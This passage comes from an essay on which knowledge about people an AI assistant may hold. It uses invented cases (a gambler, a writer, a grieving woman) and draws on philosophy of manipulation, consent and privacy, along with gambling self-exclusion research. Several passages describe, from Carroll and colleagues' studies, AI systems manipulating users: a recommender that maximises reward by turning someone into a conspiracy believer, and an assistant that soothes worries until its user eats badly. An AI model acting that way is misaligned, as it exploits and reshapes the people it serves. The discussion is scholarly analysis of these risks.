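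LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes how the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the point. Sen observed that someone who is hungry, ill and homeless can still report high satisfaction if they have learned to want little. Nussbaum was concerned with preferences deformed by injustice, ignorance or habit. The philosopher Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences more strictly, as preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for it, and would not have arisen in better conditions.

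Khader's last condition is about what a person would have wanted in a different life, which belongs to Pearl's level of imagining. Suppose Ben says, after several rejections, that he never cared about writing. To tell sour grapes from a real change of mind, his assistant would have to estimate what he would want if editors had accepted his work. The behaviour ban and the influence ban rule out most of the knowledge it would use to do this.

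An AI that looks for adaptive preferences can find them where there are none. Khader warns against mistaking a practical constraint for a psychological one. If Carla asks for a plain funeral because she has little money, she may have made a good decision. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few commentators would disregard adaptive preferences altogether. LibreTexts quotes a researcher who found only limited evidence that adaptation is widespread.

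Stated ends can also come from earlier influence. A bookmaker's messages may have taught Ana to call betting her hobby. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that conversations with AI systems can change people's beliefs too. An assistant may therefore produce some of the ends it later serves. The own-output ban makes this harder to notice, because it lets the assistant estimate how the bookmaker affected Ana but not how the assistant itself did.

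The best reply is to treat what people say as evidence of what they want, and to keep talking with them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that would record "Ana said that she wants to save" separately from "Ana wants to save", and estimate the probability that the second is true. Khader recommends that aid workers who suspect an adaptive preference discuss it with the people concerned and look for a way forward together. An assistant could do the same with Ana under any of the bans that still allow conversation. The discussion would influence her too, and someone would still have to decide whether her earlier or later view counts.

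### Ana, Ben and Carla under the three bans

The table shows the help each ban leaves available, on the generous assumption that an assistant under the stricter bans could still understand language.

| Person | Behaviour ban | Influence ban | Own-output ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Block all betting offers because she asked to save | Also predict the nights when she would bet without an offer | Also work out which offers tempt her, but not whether its own suggestion to ring her sister would help |
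| Ben | Start with a strength if he asks for that | Also predict when he will work on the draft | Also warn his tutor that harsh comments make him give up, but not choose its own opening by his likely reaction |
| Carla | List funerals at the price she names | Also predict what she would choose if nobody tried to sell her anything | Also predict how a showroom will affect her and suggest that she take a friend, but not predict whether the suggestion will upset her |

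The own-output ban is the most defensible. It allows an AI to understand people and protect them from others, which the behaviour ban and the influence ban mostly prevent. But under it, an AI cannot give help that depends on fitting its own words to the person, including most comforting and any teaching it plans over many lessons.

It is much less convincing as a limit on knowledge, because an AI that can predict how people respond to everyone else can nearly always predict how they will respond to it. Bengio and colleagues accept this in their design. Their AI, the Predictor, may forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training never rewards it for those effects. It learns from a fixed set of data, and nobody selects one version over another because of what happened after people used it. If people's reactions are later added to the data, they are treated as ordinary observations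 in a new round of training.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, and the second is the most that training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a million and training could multiply it by at most 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers should be small, but nobody has measured them for a real system. The argument also applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors, so it doesn't cover a single badly judged message to Ana.

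None of this stops a company from asking the AI for help. Under the own-output ban, an AI can still predict which of a bookmaker's offers Ana is most likely to accept and tell the bookmaker. Bengio and colleagues exclude such deliberate misuse from their guarantees. A counterfactual oracle could also answer the bookmaker's question. Whenever the machine erased its answer, the bookmaker would have to send Ana the free bet to find out whether the prediction was right.

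## Knowledge of a person's reasons versus knowledge of ways around them

A ban on predicting how people respond to influence treats all responses alike. Ana might go to bed because her assistant points out that she has already spent this month's savings, or she might bet because a bookmaker's offer arrives when she is too lonely to think about savings. Both responses are predictable, but the assistant's message works by giving her something to consider, while the bookmaker's offer works best if she doesn't think it over.

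This difference suggests another criterion, which would allow an AI to know what a person would accept as a reason for or against doing something, but not what moves them in other ways. The assistant could then predict that Ben will rewrite page two once he sees the gap in his argument. A ban on predicting responses to its own words would forbid that prediction. The criterion also fits the usual complaint about manipulation, that it gets around a person's judgement. But philosophers disagree about what that involves, so which knowledge the criterion forbids would depend on the definition used.

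### Four definitions of manipulation

One view is that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this with subliminal advertising, in which a message that viewers don't notice makes them buy a drink, though such advertising is probably much less effective than people think. If deliberation must play no part, the definition misses most everyday manipulation. For example, a man who makes his friend feel guilty about leaving early relies on her thinking about what she owes him. If the definition covers every non-rational influence, it wrongly includes things such as graphic pictures of the effects of smoking that tell smokers nothing new.

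*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". This suits the proposal to limit an AI's knowledge, because a system has to find people's vulnerabilities before it can target them. But some manipulation happens in the open. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Ana may also know why the bookmaker writes to her at half past eleven and still take the free bet.

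The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. A rival who gets Ben to despair over a misplaced comma has manipulated him in this sense. The ideals are the manipulator's own, so someone who spreads panic about a danger he sincerely believes in is not a manipulator. Nagging is a counterexample here too, since a parent can give in without acquiring a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle answered that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. This describes Ana well but the parent less well, because buying the phone may be a sensible way to get some peace.

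Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that people can manipulate others using only good arguments. In one of his cases, Jacques believes that life would be meaningless without God and that he would then have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. In another case, a man gives you honest advice for two months so that you will believe an enormous lie later, but has to leave the country before he can tell it. Gorin counts this as manipulation even though you had good reasons for everything you came to believe.

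In later work Gorin defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. A manipulator says whatever will work, whether or not it is a good reason. Dressing up for a job interview looks like a counterexample. Few people would call the applicant a manipulator, yet he would wear the suit even if he would be bad at the job, and one day's clothes are poor evidence of what he is usually like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such definitions need to specify which reasons they mean. Jacques's death, for example, followed from reasons he accepted, but perhaps not from reasons he should have accepted.

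Gorin's cases are a serious problem for the criterion. James only has to know what Jacques counts as a reason, and the criterion permits that. An AI that knew no way around anyone's reasons could still pick out the true and relevant considerations that would lead to the result it wanted. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a less drastic example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real, recent crashes.

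### Participants and objects

In his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", the philosopher P. F. Strawson drew a contrast that helps explain the criterion's appeal. People who take the *participant attitude* to someone are open to resenting, thanking or being hurt by them. People who take the *objective attitude* see the other person as something to manage, treat or cure. The Open University explains in a guide to the essay that the objective attitude leaves out some of these feelings, which makes some kinds of interaction impossible. In Strawson's examples, you can fight or talk to someone you see this way, but you can't quarrel or reason with them.

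The bookmaker takes the objective attitude to Ana. If she wrote back that gambling was ruining her, its software might treat the message as another sign of her mood, whereas her sister would be upset and would probably argue with her. Several philosophers describe manipulation in similar terms. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator uses reasons as "causal levers", and Shlomo Cohen thinks that to see someone as manipulated is to see them as a mechanism that someone else operates. Cohen also thinks that this is a matter of degree, with no clear boundary between manipulation and other influence. His chapter *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition can capture manipulation.

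But Strawson contrasts attitudes, and people with different attitudes can know the same facts. Ana's sister may know more about her lonely evenings than the bookmaker does. Strawson also accepted that decent people sometimes take the objective attitude, for example to rest from the strain of a relationship, and that parents of small children have to combine both attitudes.

Ana even takes something like the objective attitude toward herself. When she installs a site blocker in the afternoon, she is managing her own behavior, because she doesn't trust herself to listen to reason at midnight. Her loneliness is no reason to bet, but the fact that she bets when lonely is a good reason to install the blocker. The same is true of any weakness that a person knows about and regrets. It influences what they do without being a reason to do it, but it gives them a reason to take precautions. So an assistant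 allowed to know only Ana's reasons would still have to know that she bets when lonely, which is all a bookmaker needs to know to exploit her.

### How AI researchers use these definitions

AI researchers have tried to turn the philosophical definitions into something they can measure. Carroll and colleagues build on the work of Noggle and of Susser and colleagues, and describe manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions:

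- *Incentive*: influencing the person would earn the system more reward in training.
- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions will affect some objective.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: the influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

All four are hard to establish. Researchers could test for intent by changing how a system's actions affect a person and seeing whether the system adapts to keep its influence. They could test for covertness by asking people what they noticed, but people may misunderstand the system, or say they noticed something just because someone asked.

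Definitions of manipulation that require intent are hard to apply to a betting app that tries 500 messages and keeps whichever brings in the most bets, since the app has no intentions of the human kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a definition by Michael Klenk that avoids this problem. For Klenk, manipulators are negligent, in that they don't care whether their methods reveal any reasons to the person they influence. This description fits the app, or at least its designers.

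Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't accept it. Neither word fits Ana when she takes a free bet whose purpose she understands, because nobody has changed her mind about gambling or forced her. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* is more cautious, and treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, though one that sometimes backfires.

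None of the four dimensions describes what a system knows. Carroll and colleagues come closest to limiting knowledge with a technique that hides an incentive from a system by making it plan with a deliberately false model, in which its outputs don't affect certain parts of the user's mind. Someone who wanted to apply the reasons criterion could use this to build a tutor that plans as if its comments could change Ben's beliefs but not his mood. The designer would first have to decide which parts of a mind to protect, and Carroll and colleagues doubt there is an uncontroversial way to do this. An AI may not even represent beliefs and preferences separately. The tutor would also be tactless, because it would choose its first sentence on the assumption that harsh words don't discourage anyone.

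In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. They note that researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. They also expect that measures against manipulation will probably limit useful educational and emotional applications. Ben's tutor would be an example.

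Shen and colleagues applied four automated methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion to conversations between people and GPT-4o from their experiment. The results did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. This suggests that a list of known tactics is a poor guide for anyone who wants to forbid knowledge of what actually influences people. The methods may still have labelled the tactics correctly, because a guilt trip can fail to change someone's mind.

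In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when hidden influence is exposed. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation, explained how they worked and revealed the incentive behind them. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface. This is good evidence that this kind of manipulation depends on concealment. But the interface also revealed that the chatbot had an ulterior motive, which is an ordinary reason to distrust advice, so it is unclear how much exposing the tactics contributed.

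### Grief as a reason

Emotions are the hardest case for the criterion. If they are only forces that push people to act, the criterion implies that an AI should know nothing about Carla's grief. But some philosophers hold that emotions are perceptions of value, or something close to it. On this view, fear presents a dog as dangerous much as sight presents it as brown, and grief presents a death as the loss of someone who mattered.

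There are good arguments for the view. Emotions can be right or wrong about their objects, so it makes sense to tell someone that the dog is harmless and there is nothing to fear. Noggle assumes this in his definition, which distinguishes emotions that suit a situation from emotions that don't. Emotions can also register something before judgement does. Someone may feel uneasy about a friend who claims to be fine, and only later work out what was wrong. And a man who knew every fact about his brother's death but felt nothing would seem to have missed something.

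If this is right, Carla may be recognizing through her grief that the farewell matters more than the money. An assistant that set her grief aside and reasoned only about prices would then be ignoring evidence. She would be spending more in response to a reason, like a driver who brakes after seeing a child in the road.

Opponents reply that emotions need reasons of their own in a way that perceptions don't. Seeing a brown dog in the garden is enough to justify believing it is there. But "because I'm afraid of it" is a poor answer to why you believe the dog is dangerous, and you would have to mention its teeth or its growling. So the growling is the reason to keep away, and the fear adds no further reason. Likewise, Carla's reason for a good funeral would be that she loved the person who died, and an AI could know about her love without knowing about her grief.

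A second objection is that emotions often persist after we discover they are mistaken. Many people are afraid of flying although they believe it is safe. Visual illusions also persist, since two equal lines can still look unequal after you have measured them. But seeing the illusion is not irrational, while there seems to be something irrational about the passenger's fear.

The strength of an emotion is also a bad measure of value. Carla's grief may be worse after a sleepless night, and it will probably be weaker in a year, though the person she lost will have mattered just as much. Even if her grief is an accurate sign that the funeral is important, it isn't evidence that a $6,000 coffin honours anyone more than a $2,000 one.

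The objections show fairly well that grief isn't a further reason beyond the love it expresses. But the criterion still fails, because the assistant has to learn about the love from somewhere, and how Carla grieves is some of the best evidence it will get. The same evidence helps a seller estimate what she will pay. Suppose the seller tells her, "This is the last thing you can do for them." That may be nearly true, and it appeals to something she would certainly count as a reason. On Noggle's definition, it is manipulative only if the seller means it to give her feelings that, by the seller's own standards, don't suit the situation. On Gorin's, it is manipulative if the seller would say it to sell any coffin to anyone. On either definition, the seller could manipulate Carla knowing only that she loved someone.

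Treating appeals to fitting emotions as rational persuasion, and only other emotional appeals as manipulative, leaves us with almost the same question we started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we count some emotional appeals as rational, we then have to say which ones manipulate.

### The order and tone of true statements

The influence in Ben's case is much less dramatic. Suppose his assistant has four true things to tell him. His opening is vivid, his argument fails on page two, his third section repeats his second, and his ending is too abrupt. Three of these are criticisms, so 18 of the 24 possible orders begin with one. Ben reads on if the praise comes first and gives up otherwise. The statements are the same in every order, so the reasons seem to be the same too, and something else must account for the difference in what he does.

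The assistant can't avoid this by finding a neutral order. If it chose at random, Ben would give up three times out of four. If it followed the order of his pages, the result would depend on where his mistakes happened to fall. Tone raises the same difficulty, because the assistant could describe the same flaw as "this doesn't follow yet" or "this is wrong", and it has to choose some wording.

Part of the effect may still work through reasons. Readers often assume that a reviewer mentions the most important point first and that a sharp tone means a serious fault. If Ben gives up because he concludes that the draft is hopeless, the order has given him a misleading reason. The assistant can correct it by saying that all three problems are easy to fix. If he understands that and still gives up, the remaining effect has nothing to do with his reasons.

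Gorin shows how someone can abuse this kind of influence without saying anything false. A 90-year-old patient insists on a treatment that her doctor considers futile and has already decided not to provide. He knows 90% of patients survive the treatment, but he tells her 10% do not. She decides it is too risky, "refuses" it, and continues to think well of him. The two figures are equivalent, so she learned nothing from his that she couldn't have worked out from the other.

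Some defenders of *nudges*, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, argue that deliberate framing isn't manipulative because a doctor has to mention one figure first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. This is a convincing reply to the view that unavoidable influence is always innocent. It is less help to Ben's assistant, which can't avoid choosing an order the way Jones can avoid pushing his rival.

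A more useful rule would be to choose the order in which a person takes in the most relevant reasons. Gorin describes a doctor who frames the facts so that a severely depressed patient can make the decision that her own considered judgement supports. The framing compensates for an ability that the depression has weakened. Gorin calls this manipulation but does not think it is wrong. Starting with the vivid opening helps Ben in a similar way, because he then stays long enough to hear about page two. Carroll and colleagues make the related point that software that arranges maths exercises to help students learn is designed to influence them and would be useless if it didn't.

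This is a good rule for deciding what to say, but the assistant must know how Ben reacts to criticism to follow it. The criterion forbids that knowledge because his reaction is not a response to a reason.

### What the criterion can sort

Some knowledge falls clearly on one side of the line. Nobody would offer the colour of a button as a reason to place a bet, and everybody would accept needing the money for something else as a reason not to. The last column lists the facts that make the three cases difficult.

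| Person | Clearly a reason | Clearly a way around reasons | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A bet would use money she wants to save | She bets more often when the button is green | She bets when she is lonely at night |
| Ben | He wants his argument to convince a sceptical reader | He keeps paying for an app if the cancel button is hard to find | He gives up if the first sentence is critical |
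| Carla | The person who died loved a particular hymn | She picks the middle of three prices, whatever they are | She spends more while grieving |

Developers could try to remove the knowledge in the third column without losing much, since it reveals almost nothing about what these people value. That would rule out some common sales tricks, such as adding the extra subscription option that led students in Dan Ariely's experiment to choose a more expensive one. It would protect people only modestly, because a company can rediscover such facts by testing two versions of a page.

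The mixed facts are different because each also bears on what the person wants or how to help them get it, so an assistant without them would often fail Ana, Ben and Carla. Limiting the assistant to the clear reasons would not make it safe either, since James used that kind of fact against Jacques.

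## The person's own consent as the test

Ana might be glad that her assistant knows about her lonely nights but object to her bookmaker knowing the same thing. This suggests another criterion: an AI may know something about a person if that person accepts, or would accept once told, that the AI has this knowledge and how the AI uses it. The criterion permits the mixed facts that caused trouble for the line between reasons and ways around them, and nobody has to define manipulation before applying it.

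### Three kinds of acceptance

*Actual consent* is agreement a person has given. *Hypothetical consent* is agreement they would give if they were told the relevant facts and asked. An influence passes the *publicity test* if it would still work once the person was told about it. Suppose the assistant suggests at eleven at night that Ana ring her sister. It has her actual consent if she told it that afternoon to do so, and her hypothetical consent if the subject never came up but she would have said yes. The suggestion passes the publicity test if the assistant can add "because you tend to bet when you're lonely" without spoiling it.

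The publicity test goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1795 that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if their maxim, roughly the principle behind them, is "incompatible with publicity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes a related idea from John Rawls, who wanted principles of justice that do not depend on some citizens being ignorant of them. In *Nudge*, their book on steering people's choices without forcing them, Thaler and Sunstein credit Rawls with a rule that a government should not adopt a policy it could not or would not defend publicly to its own citizens.

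"Survive" could mean that the influence still works after disclosure, or that the person still accepts it. The man who threatens to burn Carla's letters has to tell her so for the threat to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same problem in Kant's own example of a ruler with irresistible power, who can safely announce that rebels will die. Conversely, a surprise police raid on the mafia isn't unjust, but it fails if the police announce the date.

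The better test is therefore whether the person would accept the practice when it is described in general terms. Citizens can approve of surprise raids without knowing the dates, and Ben can approve of an assistant that chooses its openings carefully, even if it doesn't explain each choice to him. Kant thought the test could only show that something is wrong, so a practice that passes may still be wrong.

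### People's judgements about themselves

Thaler and Sunstein say their nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) separates three kinds of case in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. Luke forgets his heart medicine and is glad when his doctor texts him. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits after seeing graphic pictures on the packet. Both men welcome the influence before and after it. Mary prefers whichever health plan her employer enrols her in, cheap or expensive, so her employer cannot use her approval to choose between them.

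Ted resembles the unwilling addict in a 1971 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt held that people have desires about their own desires. The unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants that desire not to move him to act. Frankfurt called this second desire a *second-order volition*. A willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. If Ana is like the unwilling addict, her consent to the assistant's help expresses what she wants her will to be, which is a reason to give her consent more weight than her bets.

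Another question in the notes is whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants. A man whose parents taught him that dancing is shameful may wish he had no urge to dance, but he might be freer if he danced.

### Contextual integrity

Consent is only part of what people expect when they share information. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that information should be passed on only in ways that the norms of its original setting allow. If a patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem, the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer.

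Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared. Consent is one possible condition, along with others such as confidentiality and a legal requirement. If Ana tells her assistant in confidence that she is lonely, and the assistant's maker sells this information to a bookmaker, both the recipient and the condition have changed.

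Nissenbaum judges the norms themselves by the interests of the people affected, by wider ethical and political values, and by the purpose of the setting. Patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors, which defeats the purpose of medicine. The same purpose can justify overriding a patient's wishes, for instance when a doctor reports an infectious disease.

The theory deals well with a bookmaker who infers Ana's loneliness from its own records. Nissenbaum discusses the American retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from their purchases. Customers who accept that a shop knows what they bought have not therefore accepted that it knows they are pregnant. But she notes that software can group people by "learned vulnerabilities" without identifying what they have in common. The bookmaker's program may show only that customers in group 41 respond at half past eleven. It is hard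 to say what type of information that is, or which norm covers it.

AI assistants raise a further difficulty because they have no settled norms. According to Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), applying the theory to a new setting means finding an older one that resembles it, as its supporters did when they compared search engines to public libraries. If a flow of information breaks the older setting's norms, we then ask whether it serves good ends anyway. But an assistant resembles a friend, a diary, a doctor and a shop, which have very different norms. Diamantis expects companies with better lawyers to win most arguments of this kind. That prediction about courts may be wrong, but the theory is still vague about which norms apply to an assistant.

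The five items also leave out what the recipient does with the information. Nissenbaum writes that her collaborator Anupam Datta urged her to add use as a sixth item, and that she is increasingly persuaded.

### Gamblers who exclude themselves

Self-exclusion schemes let gamblers ask a casino or betting site to refuse their custom for a set period. They are a real case of people asking others to act on a weakness for their benefit. Sweden has run a national scheme covering all licensed gambling since 2019. (Some countries also let a relative or a casino exclude a gambler who has not asked for it, which is a different matter.)

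It is unclear how many people want this kind of help. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said they did. In a reply, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) objects that the question covered every issue, large or small, in every domain of life. The question also began "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. Sugden would rather count people who use a "panic button" that locks them out of their betting accounts. One British firm with 2.7 million online users reported about 3,000 such locks a week. If nobody used the button twice, that would be about 6% of users in a year.

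Håkansson and Komzia (2023, *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*) surveyed 1,505 people in Sweden who had gambled in the past year and found that 9% had excluded themselves from gambling at some point. These figures don't contradict Sunstein's, since most gamblers don't need to exclude themselves and may lack self-control about something else.

Many people gamble despite the bans. In an earlier Swedish survey, *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, 38% of those who had excluded themselves reported gambling anyway. Håkansson and Komzia note that people typically do so on sites outside the country's jurisdiction. The review *Self-exclusion from gambling: A toothless tiger?* cites a study of people who had banned themselves for life, in which only 13% had not gambled at all over an average of 6.1 years. This is a strict measure, because even a single bet counts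 as a failure.

Measures of harm are more encouraging. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a study in which people had fewer symptoms of problem gambling six months after excluding themselves. The fifth who had tried to breach the ban improved less. *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level* finds that reviews agree that participants generally benefit but differ on whether participants gamble less. It leaves the schemes' effectiveness an open question. People who sign up have already decided to change, and many presumably sign up at their worst moment, so some would have improved without a ban.

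The schemes show that help based on a weakness may require very little knowledge of it. A register needs a name and an end date, but not the fact that Ana bets when she is lonely. The schemes also show that when people consent to help with one thing, the help may work partly through another, such as their sense of shame. In one programme described in the review of harm-minimisation tools, gamblers who had asked for help kept to the ban mainly because they feared the embarrassment of being caught.

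### Consent that someone has engineered

A company that knows how to influence people can use the same knowledge to get their consent. It might ask Ana whether she would like "offers chosen just for you" a minute after she has won. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in which people's stated preferences depended on how they were asked. Describing a treatment by its death rate, as Gorin's doctor did, can make people favour it less.

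A partial reply is to apply the test to the request for consent too. Ana would probably object to a request timed for just after a win, when she is more likely to agree, so her agreement would not count. This deals with tricks that people would resent, but it doesn't help with Mary, who would be content with either health plan and might not mind knowing why.

Cases like hers are difficult because, as Sugden explains, a judgement that depends on the context can't be used to choose the context. Sugden and Sunstein both discuss a patient, Thomas, who will accept an operation if his doctor stresses the benefits and refuse it if his doctor stresses the risks. Sunstein thinks Thomas will be content either way. Sugden replies that he may read a website with the opposite emphasis on his way to the operating theatre and wish he had chosen differently. For such cases, Sunstein proposes looking directly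 at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. Both are sensible, but neither uses the person's own consent as the test.

### Inferences that nobody agreed to

People also consent without knowing what an AI will work out about them. One lender's data linked buying premium birdseed to being a good credit risk, which few buyers would have expected. Nissenbaum argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that clearer privacy policies won't solve this, because nobody can understand all the relevant facts when they agree.

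Asking for consent again whenever the AI infers something new would help, but the AI can ask only after it has made the inference. For example, an assistant can't ask Ana whether it may know that she bets when lonely until it already suspects that she does. Consent can therefore control what the assistant keeps and how it acts much more effectively than what it learns.

A better reply is to ask people to consent to purposes, which are easier to foresee. Ana can allow whatever helps her save and forbid everything else, much as Lopez would allow detailed models of people only for specified purposes. Her consent still covers only facts about her. The model's general knowledge of lonely people comes from millions of other writers, and she can't give or refuse consent on their behalf. Persuasion experiments suggest that this general knowledge is enough for a good deal of manipulation.

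### Earlier and later selves

Even honest, well-informed consent can change over time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. In another version, the assistant has learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does, so it soothes them until she eats badly and is content. Alice now endorses what it did, but she would have been horrified at the start.

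Their model gives a person a different reward function in each *cognitive state*, which includes their beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences. The AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all the reward functions and how its actions change them, so any remaining difficulty doesn't come from ignorance. They compare eight standards for what the AI should maximise:

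| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, about that moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence is fine if it wins them over |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early views and make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them to improve on that, and may still push them somewhere bad |
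| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they change | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard to the future | Some influence pays at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each of whom must find the result no worse than inaction | Often only inaction is allowed |

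Maximising real-time reward can lead a recommender to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but it makes him a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. The total reaches +100 by the third exposure, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible states who cannot return to the original one. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Planning less far ahead isn't reliably safer, because clickbait raises reward immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

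Consent given in advance corresponds to initial reward, which fails in the case of Derek. He longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him one, unhappy, for good. Approval after the fact corresponds to final reward, which would excuse what the assistant did to Alice. Requiring the consent of every possible self avoids both results, but a single dissenting self would then stop the AI from acting.

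Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must trade off the risk of doing too little against the risk of influencing people in ways they would not want. Their examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

Kanwal and Tran reply that a standard that usually recommends inaction is of little use, since AI systems will influence people anyway. They would let an AI try to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change that person. One limit, *inner coherence*, caps the total conflict over time between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another, *reflective endorsement*, caps how dissatisfied the person would be when looking back from the end.

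Neither limit would have protected Alice, because once she stopped worrying about her health, her wants and values no longer conflicted, and she endorsed the result. Her protection would have to come from the bounds against manipulation that Kanwal and Tran also want, but setting those bounds again requires defining manipulation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes of mind, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, and argues that telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question to populations whose values drift.

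### Ana at noon and at midnight

At noon Ana asks her assistant to block the betting site on lonely nights. At midnight she tells it to lift the block. Suppose that when calm she values every night of saving at 1 and every night of betting at 0, and that when lonely she reverses these values. She is lonely on six nights out of 30, and without the block she bets on exactly those nights.

| Who judges the month | Without the block | With the block |
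|---|---|---|
| Calm Ana, for all 30 nights | 24 | 30 |
| Lonely Ana, for all 30 nights | 6 | 0 |
| Ana as she is on each night | 30 | 24 |

Ana wants the block when she is calm but not when she is lonely. If the block is judged each night by what she wants that night, it counts as harmful on the nights she is lonely. If she has to agree to it in both moods, the assistant does nothing. When she is lonely, she would also gladly consent to the bookmaker's free bet.

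There are good reasons to side with calm Ana. She knew about the lonely nights when she asked for the block, but at midnight she is hardly thinking about the rest of the month. She is also the one who will have to live without the money, and she can lift a block tomorrow more easily than she can win back tonight's losses. But these are reasons to think one consent is wiser than the other, so they rest on a view about good judgement or her interests.

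They also don't always favour the calm self. Suppose Ana has quarrelled with her sister and, out of pride, tells the assistant at noon to block her sister's number. At midnight she is lonely and wants to ring. The values in the table could be the same, with silence in place of saving, yet many people would side with lonely Ana. Carroll and colleagues point out that, in Bob's case, a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

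Self-exclusion schemes settle the matter by fixing a period in advance. An assistant could do something similar by lifting the block at noon the next day if Ana still wants that, so that only a lasting wish counts. This suits Ana's betting, but it deliberately favours her calm self, since she is usually calm at noon. In interviews for *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, users of the Swedish scheme reported major advantages but wanted clearer obstacles to gambling again once the ban ended.

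### Ben and Carla

The consent test works best in Ben's case. His assistant can tell him once that it will start with a strength because he tends to give up otherwise, and ask whether he minds. He might discount the praise after that, but if it is true and specific, he can check it against his draft. An app that hid the problem on page two to keep him coming back could not tell him its reason in this way, and neither could a rival who opened with harsh criticism to make him quit. Ben asked for frank comments, so he might refuse the gentler opening, and the assistant should respect that even if he then abandons the draft.

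Carla is much harder to ask. Two days after the death, asking her permission to take her grief into account could hurt her, and she might agree to anything to end the conversation. If the assistant relies on hypothetical consent instead, it has to guess what she would say on reflection, and it may know her only as she is this week. The funeral seller may find consent easier to get. He can tell her openly that he shows the finest coffin first because many families want the best for someone they loved. She may thank him and buy the coffin, though it would still be unclear whether she was right to.

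## Limits on use instead of limits on knowledge

A funeral seller and a grief counsellor might know the same things about Carla, but the counsellor is not allowed to use them to sell her a coffin. Perhaps there is no workable line between kinds of knowledge, and the limit should apply to what an AI does with what it knows. An assistant could then know about Ana's lonely nights, Ben's reaction to criticism and Carla's grief, as long as it never used that knowledge against them.

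### Professional duties

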